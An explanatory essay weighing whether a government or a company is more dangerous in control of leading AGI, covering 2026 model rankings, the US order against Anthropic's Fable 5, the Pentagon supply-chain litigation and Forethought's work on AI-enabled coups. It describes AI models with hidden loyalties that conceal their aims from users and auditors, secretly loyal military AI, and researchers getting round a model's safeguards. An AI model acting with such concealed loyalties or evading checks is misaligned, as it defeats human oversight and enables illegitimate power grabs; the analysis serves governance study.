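# Government or private company: who is more dangerous in control of a leading AGI effort?

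## What it means for a government or a company to control AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work, including AI research. The term has no official definition, and some companies and scholars use it more strictly than others. The ability to do AI research matters most for the question of who should control AGI, because a system with that ability can help build its successor. The organisation that develops one first may therefore pull further ahead of its rivals.

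A leading AGI effort is the organisation, or small group of organisations, whose AI is ahead of all rivals. The holder is the government or company that has the final say over that effort. In practice, a small number of people decide in either case. "Government" mostly means the head of the executive and the agencies under them, and "company" means a chief executive, a board and the controlling shareholders.

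Unlike a company, a government commands police and an army. But a democratic government answers to voters and courts, while a company answers mainly to its owners. Most of the disagreement about which is more dangerous is over how much each of these differences matters once the government or company also has AGI.

### Who leads in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies, lead AI development with their Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among these three, although xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build models. No government runs a publicly known effort of comparable strength.

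Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close together, and their order changes from month to month. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score. On 27 October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 points and GPT-6 Astra at 57, while Google's best model scored 50. Three weeks later, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 was first, GPT-6.2 Astra was second, and Google had a new model at 60.

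*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 on a different index, kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so the two-point gap equals roughly seven weeks of progress. The gap is well within the margin of error for a single model.

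Chinese developers are further back, though estimates of the gap vary by source and date. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In one popular ranking in July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese firm Moonshot, placed above the model that had been Anthropic's flagship until June, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. By October the lead looked larger again. Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open-weight model, the kind that anyone can download and run, although Moonshot had not yet released the weights. The gap between the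 best open-weight model and the best model overall grew from 3 points to 12 when Artificial Analysis revised its index. Some of that increase probably comes from the revision, since most of the new index rests on private tests that developers cannot train on.

The two countries' industries are also structured differently. Gul counts dozens of Chinese firms with competitive models, including the food-delivery company Meituan, and sees no single champion among them.

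If the US government took charge of all three American companies, the same models would give it a longer lead than they give any one company now. The leading company is only weeks ahead of the other two, while the government's nearest rivals would be in China, several months behind. These figures cover only models that outsiders can test, though, and a company may have something stronger in-house.

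### Owning a company and controlling its AI

Control is the power to decide on training, release, permitted uses and access to the model. It can come apart from ownership. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the word "nationalization" hides as much as it reveals, because formal seizure is only the far end of a range and governments can take over particular decisions long before that. Five of those decisions matter most:

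- What to train. The developer chooses how much computing power to spend, which data to use and which behaviour to reward. These choices largely settle whose instructions a model follows and which requests it refuses.
- Who holds the weights. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it, and can usually retrain it to drop its safeguards. A developer that publishes the weights gives up this power for good.
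- When to release. A company can sell a model at once, keep it for its own research, or hold it back as too dangerous. Anthropic did the last of these in 2026 with Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and gave it only to selected organisations.
- Which uses to allow. Anthropic ruled out mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and this led to its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026.
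- Who gets access. Different people can get different versions. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. The public got Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and a small number of trusted partners got Mythos 5, with fewer.

American companies made all five decisions themselves for most of 2026, but for eighteen days in June Anthropic did not. It released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control order. The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone.

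The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and had used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that officials had offered only verbal evidence, but it complied. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new filter against the technique, and that the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to future models. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed the change and wrote that the government had spent the two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports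 that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Most of the technical detail here comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the flaw look small, and The Cairo Review notes that the full facts remain classified or disputed. It is much clearer who decided what. Anthropic's shareholders still owned the company, and its engineers still held the weights and built the fix, but the government decided who could use the product. A good practical test of control is whose view prevails when owner and state disagree. In June 2026 the state prevailed on access, and nothing suggests that it tried to prevail on training or to take the weights.

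A government could also own part of an AI company without having a say over its models. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes that governments hold small stakes in AI companies with their voting rights capped or suspended.

### From private firm to state laboratory

Between a company that makes all five decisions and a government that makes them all lies a range of arrangements.

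| Arrangement | Owner | Who makes the five decisions | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private firm under ordinary law | Shareholders | The company; courts and regulators mostly act after harm | American AI companies before 2023 |
| Private firm with state oversight | Shareholders | The company, but officials receive reports and may test models early | The voluntary 30-day early access in the US executive order of June 2026 |
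| Soft nationalization | Shareholders | The company, but the state can overrule it on key decisions | Fable 5 from 12 to 30 June 2026 |
| Nationalized company | The state | Managers who answer to the state | No leading AI effort |
| State laboratory | The state | Officials, who direct the research themselves | No leading AI effort; nuclear-weapons programmes are the usual comparison |

Nationalization is the transfer of a company's ownership to the state. Soft nationalization is state control over a company's key decisions while the company stays in private hands. Some writers use "nationalization" more loosely. Kalash, for example, counts equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and dependence on government contracts, and concludes that nationalization has already begun. Under the strict definition, it has not begun at any of the three leading companies.

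The Cairo Review expects the United States to move through this range in stages. The government would first seek reports and tests to see what the companies are doing, then attach conditions to some training runs and releases. Classified versions of models, military dependence on them and a government claim on computing capacity would follow. Seizure would be a last resort in a crisis, partly because it would raise questions of compensation, liability and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly. The middle of the table, with private owners, security clearances and government priority in an emergency, fits American law and politics better and is much like the defence industry.

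China reaches a similar result by different means. Its government can steer private AI firms through licensing, allocation of computing power, procurement and direct administrative instructions, so it has less need to seize them. Seizing them could also drive away scarce researchers and slow the firms' work. Chinese firms are therefore probably further from formal nationalization than many American analysts assume, but closer than American firms to government control in practice.

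The table includes only two parties, but there are often more. Leading models run largely in the data centres of a few cloud companies, including Amazon, whose researchers found the weakness in Fable 5. A cloud company that can raise an alarm or withdraw its machines has some influence over a model's release, even though it is neither the model's owner nor the state.

Further down the table, the state makes more of the decisions and the company makes fewer, but this does not necessarily raise or lower the danger. The power to block a release lets a state check the company, but it also removes an obstacle for a state that wants to abuse AI.

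### What "more dangerous" means

One holder is more dangerous than another if its control would lead us to expect more harm from abuse. Abuse here means using AGI to take or keep power that nobody lawfully gave the holder, or to do serious harm to people who cannot refuse. Accidents, and AI that escapes its holder's control, are separate risks which either kind of holder would run. Expected harm is the product of five factors:

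Expected harm = chance of a decisive lead × chance of an attempt × chance that the checks fail × severity × duration

A decisive lead is one so large that rivals could not match or counter the holder's AI in time to stop it. A check is any person, rule or institution able to stop, expose or remove a holder who abuses control. The chance of a successful abuse is the chance that a holder gains a decisive lead, times the chance that it then tries to abuse that lead, times the chance that every check then fails. Severity is the harm the abuse does each year, and duration is the number of years it lasts. Duration can matter more than all the other factors if there is lock-in, where one group's control becomes so durable that later generations cannot undo it.

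Most of the following sections deal mainly with one factor. The routes from control of AGI to control of a country affect severity. Coercion between state and company, elections and courts, boards and shareholders, disclosure, the freedom of customers and citizens to leave, and refusal by employees affect the chance that the checks fail. Succession affects duration. Political regime and mixed arrangements come last because they can change several factors at once.

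An example with invented numbers shows how the factors trade off. Suppose A and B are a government and a company, in either order, and each has a 30 percent chance of gaining a decisive lead. A is more tempted to abuse such a lead and would attempt it 20 percent of the time, against 8 percent for B. But A faces strong checks, which fail 10 percent of the time, while B faces weak ones, which fail 50 percent of the time. Successful abuse by either would cause 10 units of harm a year for 20 years, or 200 units in total.

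For A, the chance of a successful abuse is 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.10, or 0.6 percent, and the expected harm is 1.2 units. For B, the chance is 0.30 × 0.08 × 0.50, or 1.2 percent, and the expected harm is 2.4 units. B is less than half as likely to attempt an abuse, but its expected harm is twice as high because its checks are five times as likely to fail. B would be safer than A only if its checks failed less than a quarter of the time.

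The ranking is easy to reverse. If A, once in power, would hold on for 50 years instead of 20, its expected harm would rise to 3 units and A would be the worse holder. Settling one factor, such as whether company executives or politicians have better motives, is therefore not enough to settle the comparison.

Multiplying the factors also ignores that the chance of an attempt can depend on the strength of the checks. A holder can usually see how strong its checks are. B's 8 percent chance of an attempt might assume that B expects resistance, and it could rise once B noticed that very little stood in its way. Strong checks would then discourage some attempts and stop others, so any estimate that treats the chance of an attempt as a fixed trait of the holder will understate how much checks reduce the risk.

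## How control of AGI could become control of a country

Everyone who has tried to seize or abuse power has needed other people's help. Soldiers enforce orders, officials carry out policy, and technicians keep the electricity and telephones working, and any of them can refuse. An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power in which a small group uses advanced AI in place of many of these people. It is the most direct way control of AGI could become control of a country.

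### Why rulers have needed willing people

There are two main kinds of coup. In a military coup, officers take over by force or the threat of it. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the limits on their power, for example by filling the courts with loyalists. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, of the research group Forethought, gives Venezuela as the best example of an executive coup. It had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian.

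A military coup can succeed with few active supporters. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, a book by Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid killing one another and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince each unit that all the others have accepted the new leaders, often by seizing radio stations and announcing victory. A tenth of an army could prevail over a loyal majority if the loyal soldiers did not know how many others were also loyal. Such coups are rare in established democracies because soldiers there expect one another to uphold the constitution.

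Governing after a coup takes many more people than carrying it out. Davidson cites a military regime in Ghana that handed power back because discontent was widespread and the country could not function without people outside the army. An executive coup needs civilian help from the start. The head of state has to find officials who will enforce doubtful orders, and has to offer supporters a justification they can repeat in public.

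Companies have seldom staged coups, and the known cases mostly involve rich American firms in very poor countries, such as the fruit company behind the phrase "banana republic". Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to take over a country. One reason he gives is that soldiers have to operate the weapons. Another is that a government buys from several manufacturers, which would all have to collude. Both obstacles would shrink if AI operated the weapons and only one or two companies could supply that AI.

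### The three risk factors

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could make coups easier if it surpasses the best human experts at skills such as strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking. The quantity of AI labour matters as well as its quality. They estimate that by 2030 a leading company could afford to run one to ten billion copies of a human-level system, if each copy needed no more computing power than a human brain. Each copy could work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would equal 5 to 50 billion workers. The assumption about computing power could easily be wrong, but even a thousandth of that workforce would be larger than the US armed forces.

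**AI workforces loyal to one leader.** Unlike human staff, who have loyalties of their own, an AI workforce has whatever loyalties its developers train into it. A head of state could insist that military AI obey the commander-in-chief, and could point out that drones have never checked whether an order was lawful. Davidson thinks current US law might allow this. The framers of the Constitution clearly meant to limit the president's control of the army, but they wrote no rule for an army of robots. A war or other emergency would make it easier to push such a design through. A better design would also be hard to write, because someone has to decide what the AI should do when the president and the courts disagree about what is legal.

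AI does not have to obey in this way. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its models, tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters, a passage that *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* calls the most striking in the document. But Anthropic can rewrite this rule, and the rule has no effect on other developers' models.

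Refusal by AI systems might not be enough to stop a coup. Davidson supposes that 10 percent of military AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and that the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. The coup could still succeed for the reason Singh gives, that nobody would be resisting it.

A model could have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve its users while secretly serving someone else. Researchers have already built simple models that conceal their aims until a chosen moment, although Forethought describes the deception in current systems as basic and easy to discover. The person most likely to create a hidden loyalty is the head of an AI company. Today this would require the help of many engineers, some of whom would probably reveal it. If AI did most of the development work, far fewer people would see what went into a model, and one generation of models could pass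 its hidden loyalty on to the next. Outside auditors might miss it because their own AI was weaker or the company gave them too little access.

Davidson also sees serious obstacles to this plan. Someone might invent a better test for hidden loyalties years later and run it on an old copy of the model. Armies use hundreds of different systems, and contractors and military staff would check many of them, so a loyalty hidden in a general-purpose model might never reach the weapons. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, added that a company that knows how to train a model to hide its goals has reason to fear that the model is hiding goals from the company too. Davidson replied that a company might trust its own private tests, but he agreed that the fear would make some leaders hesitate.

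A few people could gain exclusive access to AI far better than everyone else's. Rising costs or a government decision to merge companies could reduce the number of leading developers. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. Access could also narrow inside a company. Many employees can currently use the newest models, and the public gets a restricted version some months later. As models become more dangerous, companies will probably limit access further, but a chief executive or senior official could demand an exemption. The few who kept access would have better advice on law, strategy and public opinion than the judges, legislators and journalists who might oppose them.

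Each factor can strengthen the others. A chief executive whose AI staff obey without question can order them to build hidden loyalties into later models. A head of state with exclusive access to advanced AI can ask it how to get loyal AI into the army despite political opposition.

### What each kind of leader has and lacks

Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. These groups start from very different positions.

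| | Head of state | Military officials | Company leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already have | Legal authority, command of the armed forces, control of government agencies, public legitimacy | Troops, weapons, secure networks, a say in what the military buys | The model, the computers that run it, the technical staff |
| Loyal AI workforce | Can demand it openly as commander-in-chief | Can shape the chain of command for autonomous weapons, but the head of state will want the same control | Can create one inside the company, but cannot order the state to adopt it |
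| Hidden loyalties | Have little need for them, and would need help from a developer | Would need help from a developer | Best placed to create them, but face the highest technical hurdle |
| Exclusive access | Must obtain it from a company or take over the project | Could have it for some tools through security clearances | Have it by default until release |
| Still lack | The model and the staff who can retrain it | Political legitimacy, the model, authority over civilians | Armed force, legal authority, legitimacy |

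A company leader with control of the AI has no army, and to gain control of one would have to get AI systems with hidden loyalties past military security. A head of state already has an army and needs only an AI that follows orders, which need not be the most advanced model or one that nobody else has.

Company leaders who secretly make AI systems loyal to themselves risk a scandal if anyone finds out, whereas a head of state can build a loyal AI workforce in public, claiming a legitimate reason for each step and defeating opponents one at a time. Davidson considers this the main reason to think an executive coup is more likely than a company coup, although he sees arguments on both sides.

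He puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at roughly 10 percent and calls the number "very made up". He gives two of the necessary steps perhaps a 40 percent chance each, which would give 16 percent for both. He adds that the figure should perhaps be higher, because the coup could come from either a company or the executive. The estimate covers both routes together, so it does not show which is more dangerous.

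### Would a company's own government stop it?

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, argues in its paper *AGI and World Government* (2026) that a private company is the least likely holder of AGI to end up ruling the world. He starts from the fact that whoever builds AGI first must decide whose instructions it follows, and the simplest choice is to give the project's own governing board the final say. If the AGI then improves itself very quickly, the project could gain a large enough advantage to disarm other countries and prevent anyone else from building a rival. It would then be a world government in practice, even if its founders had not intended that.

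How likely this is depends on who runs the project. A company starts with far less force than its government, which can monitor it and, if it becomes too powerful, take it over or threaten to. A government has no such authority above it, but other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips until it shared the model weights. A consortium of governments would be even harder to restrain because it would have more force, could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer potential enemies outside. By this argument, a company is the least likely of the three to rule the world and a consortium is the most likely.

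MacAskill nevertheless prefers a consortium of democracies to a single government, and a single government to a company. Company boards were never meant to govern political power, and a chief executive with AGI might outwit or ignore the board. Even if the board kept control, power would rest with the largest shareholders, who probably represent a small fraction of society. He thinks a company is less likely than a government to succeed in taking control of a country, but that the outcome would be worse if it did. He also expects the government to intervene in a private project anyway, in haste and without allies. He says he holds these conclusions weakly.

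This argument does not show that a company is safer, for two reasons. First, a company might dominate its own country without coming close to ruling the world. Second, if the government prevents a company coup by taking over the company, an executive coup becomes easier, because the head of state gains the model and the technical staff, which the table above lists as what a head of state lacks.

The argument also depends on three conditions, and the US order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 partly tested each of them.

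First, the government has to notice in time. In June it did, but with Amazon's help, and the model was already on sale. Models used only inside a company are the bigger worry, because outsiders can't test them and companies use new models internally for months before release. If AI has sped up research by then, a few months could be enough to gain a very large lead.

The government must also be able to act. By its own account, Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m., and it said the same day that it was complying. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the order was probably based on a 2018 export-control law that lets the Commerce Department impose licence requirements by private letter. Officials had often used such letters for chip exports to China, but never so broadly. The episode shows that the US government can quickly stop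 a cooperative company from selling a model. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if the company resisted or the army already depended on its AI. The order, as Anthropic described it, applied to foreign nationals, so American staff could keep using both models internally. Such an order would do little to stop a chief executive who was using a model in secret.

Finally, the government must not be the company's partner or under its influence. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) warns that merging the leading projects would bring the resulting project closer to the government, because the president has limited attention and a single project would get more of it than each of several would. The merged project would also have no rival with the skill and motive to expose it. The paper concludes, with a lot of uncertainty, that merging is probably harmful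 on balance.

A government can also favour one company without any merger. The US government never published the June order or its reasons, and Just Security reports speculation that officials had singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. A government that treats one company harshly for political reasons could be lenient with another for the same reasons.

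All three conditions have to hold at once. If each held 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, all three would hold only about half the time. In practice they are probably linked, because very fast progress would make it harder to notice a problem and to act on it.

### Mythos and the size of the lead

Forethought's coup report describes a small group with far superior hacking ability taking over a largely automated army. About a year after the report was published, Anthropic restricted Mythos, which could find software flaws and exploit them on its own. Those abilities made the scenario seem less distant, and some writers on AI governance concluded that a small group would now need fewer skilled accomplices to cause serious disruption at a critical moment.

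People disagreed about Anthropic's decision to restrict the model. The organisations it chose, including Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase, could repair their systems before others had similar tools. Supporters saw a useful precedent, since hacking is a poor way to gain power if the defenders have already fixed the flaws. Critics objected that a private company was deciding, by its own criteria, who could protect themselves. Some used Singh's theory to argue that the longer only one organisation has a capability, the more tempting it is to control. In their view, the government or a rival faction would try to take it over, the company would use it for its own ends, or others would acquire it too.

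The June order brought the government into those decisions. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers, including Cisco and the security firm Dragos, kept access to the preview version. The European Union's cybersecurity agency lost access.

Mythos did not stay unique for long, though. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures the length of the hacking tasks they can complete reliably. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that this length doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then both far exceeded that trend. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, a newer version of Mythos succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos also completed a second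 simulation that no model had solved before, so it had a real lead but was far from a monopoly. The simulated networks were small and undefended, and the attacker began with access to them, so the results are weak evidence of how either model would perform against a well-guarded military system.

Critics of coup scenarios often object that they assume one project pulls far ahead, very fast. How much a lead matters does depend heavily on the pace of progress. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a company seven weeks ahead of its nearest rival could handle tasks about 1.3 times as long. A seven-month lead, the average American lead over China, would make them about 2.8 times as long. Neither lead looks decisive. But if automated research cut the doubling time to two weeks, a pace nobody has observed, the seven-week lead would mean tasks about 11 times as long.

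MacAskill accepts much of this. He says the first AGI might initially change little because research could hit bottlenecks, competitors could soon catch up and effects on the physical world could be slow, and that nobody knows how fast or how concentrated progress will be. Davidson is also unsure whether exclusive access would be enough for an executive coup without loyal AI already in the army. The clearest way to carry out such a coup would be to build new weapons quickly in automated factories, which assumes a great deal about what superhuman AI could do.

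The objection weakens the case against companies more than the case against governments. A company coup depends on a large lead, because the company has to deceive or overpower a state that starts out much stronger. A head of state who puts obedient AI into the army and the civil service doesn't need a lead. Slower progress would give that leader more time to do this, but it would also give legislatures more time to forbid it. In an interview with Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the coup report, warns that power could also become extremely concentrated through gradual changes, without anyone deliberately seizing it. In that case there might never be a clear moment for a court or a general to step in.

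## What a state can do to an AI company, and what a company can do in return

A government can fine a company, sue it, search its offices and send police if it defies a court, and no one in the country can do the same to the government. Courts can rule against the government, but they depend on officials to carry out their rulings. If force alone decided disputes, a state would win any dispute with a company on its territory.

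States seldom go that far, because they need what large companies make and the law limits what officials can do to those companies. Several disputes in 2026 tested how much this protects a company that builds leading AI.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, as Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts in her ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a contract worth up to $200 million. It supplied a version for government, Claude Gov, with looser terms than the public one. Agencies could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon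 picks and attacks targets without human supervision.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions on the use of Claude with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which covered autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to be used in war without human supervision, and that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law does not address. Pentagon officials thought that a supplier should not limit lawful military operations.

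Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military, military contractors and other federal agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

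The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders. President Trump used it in 2020 to press General Motors to build ventilators. It's much less clear that the Act could have forced Anthropic to drop its two restrictions. Under Commerce Department regulations, a supplier may reject such an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, unless the department directs otherwise. Anthropic could have said that the restrictions were regular terms, and the department could have directed it to accept the order anyway. An order to retrain Claude to refuse less would have raised harder questions, because the government would have been demanding a new product from unwilling engineers.

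Hegseth's two threats were also hard to reconcile. As Judge Lin pointed out, one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other treated it as a danger. The government carried out only the threat to apply the label.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

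The Pentagon wrote its justification afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, signed a four-page memo the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the formal designation a day later. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote "we are very close here".

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about working with it. The company estimated that the measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue if they stood. It sued on 9 March, and Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. During that stage of the case, the Justice Department retreated from Hegseth's announcement. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that government lawyers conceded that contractors could keep using Claude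 for work outside the Pentagon.

In her final ruling on 27 August, Judge Lin found for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the government on 25 September.

### Why two courts could disagree

Hegseth had relied on two supply chain laws, which are challenged in different courts. Only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under the other law, which covers only the Pentagon, begin in district court. The D.C. Circuit was therefore never reviewing Judge Lin's work, as the law firm Jones Walker explains. The government appealed her March order to the Ninth Circuit, which put the appeal on hold to wait for the D.C. Circuit.

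| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, for the Pentagon's national security systems | The 2018 Act, for federal agencies generally |
| What the court reviewed | Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the formal label | The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude |
| Whose conduct can create a supply chain risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
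| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Fair procedure | The Pentagon had to hear Anthropic before acting | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |

The wording of the laws explains part of the split. Judge Lin had to decide whether an adversary might sabotage or subvert a military system, and she found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would. The 2018 Act applies to any person who might "sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to "deny" or disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), read these words as not requiring bad intent. According to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic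 in court, he reasoned that to "manipulate" can mean simply to operate or control with skill, and to "deny" can mean to decline to allow. He therefore considered what Anthropic did, whatever its reasons.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented on this point. She thought Congress had written the law against hostile actors who work by deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable becomes a supply chain risk. Nearly every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so that reading affects many companies besides Anthropic.

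The courts disagreed about free speech because they weighed the same events differently, not because of the statutes, since the same First Amendment applied in both cases. Judge Katsas relied on Claude's refusals of tasks for government users, and on a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation overseas. Judge Lin had looked at similar incidents and given them little weight. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had met refusals because they were using the commercial model, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The concern about the operation came from one executive's comment to a contractor, and Amodei had confirmed that Anthropic had no objection.

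The government had also dropped its most alarming claim. Michael first told Judge Lin that Anthropic might shut Claude off in the middle of an operation. But Anthropic cannot reach, change or switch off a copy that the Pentagon has already installed, and government lawyers later argued instead that the company might secretly alter future versions. Judge Lin took this shift as a sign of pretext. The D.C. Circuit deferred much more to the Pentagon on national security. Its majority wrote that balancing the competing risks was up to the president and the secretary, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

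Judge Lin's account of the motive is more persuasive, because officials announced the punishment before they had written down a reason. The D.C. Circuit's decision is easier to defend on a narrower point, that a military may avoid a product whose maker builds in refusals. Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon could buy AI from another company. The courts disagreed about whether it could also label this one a security risk.

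On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's running summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would take the case. He noted that the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The panel may not be typical of the whole court. Trump appointed both judges in the majority, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. An earlier Republican president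 appointed Henderson, who dissented.

So far each side has kept what it cared about most. Anthropic never agreed to the two uses, and the Pentagon has nearly finished replacing Claude. The effect on other companies may be larger. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. If so, the government could win some later disputes before the public hears of them.

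### The June order against Fable 5

In June, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with an order that took effect within hours and that no judge reviewed. The government got its way much faster than in the supply chain dispute, which had by then been in court for three months.

Export-control law helps explain the difference. It treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so an order about exports could reach Anthropic's own foreign staff in California. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the probable basis for the order, also exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the law companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies. Anthropic could still have brought a constitutional claim, but it could not simply have argued that the decision was arbitrary, as it did against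 the Pentagon. Individuals who knowingly break export controls face up to 20 years in prison.

Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the restriction ended by negotiation, after the Commerce Department had reviewed the security concerns. The 18-day dispute left the government with more influence over future releases than it had before, because Anthropic had promised officials earlier access to later models.

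These two episodes suggest that a government's power over a company depends heavily on which law it uses. Officials lost part of their case when they tried to punish a company in public and gave reasons a judge could examine, but they met no legal resistance when they sent a private letter. A company's right to sue is a weak check on an order that takes effect at once and ends before a court could hear the case.

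### What it would take to seize a company

Seizing a company outright is harder. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' presidents stayed in charge, but as managers for the government. The companies sued, and eight weeks after the order the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, 6–3, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to act must come from a law or from the Constitution, and that neither allowed this seizure. A few years earlier, Congress had considered giving presidents the power to seize companies in labour disputes and had decided against it.

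Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has since been more influential. He thought a president is strongest when acting with Congress's approval, weaker when Congress has been silent, and weakest when acting against its wishes. A president who seized an AI company without a statute would probably be in the weakest position or close to it. The Defense Production Act once included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

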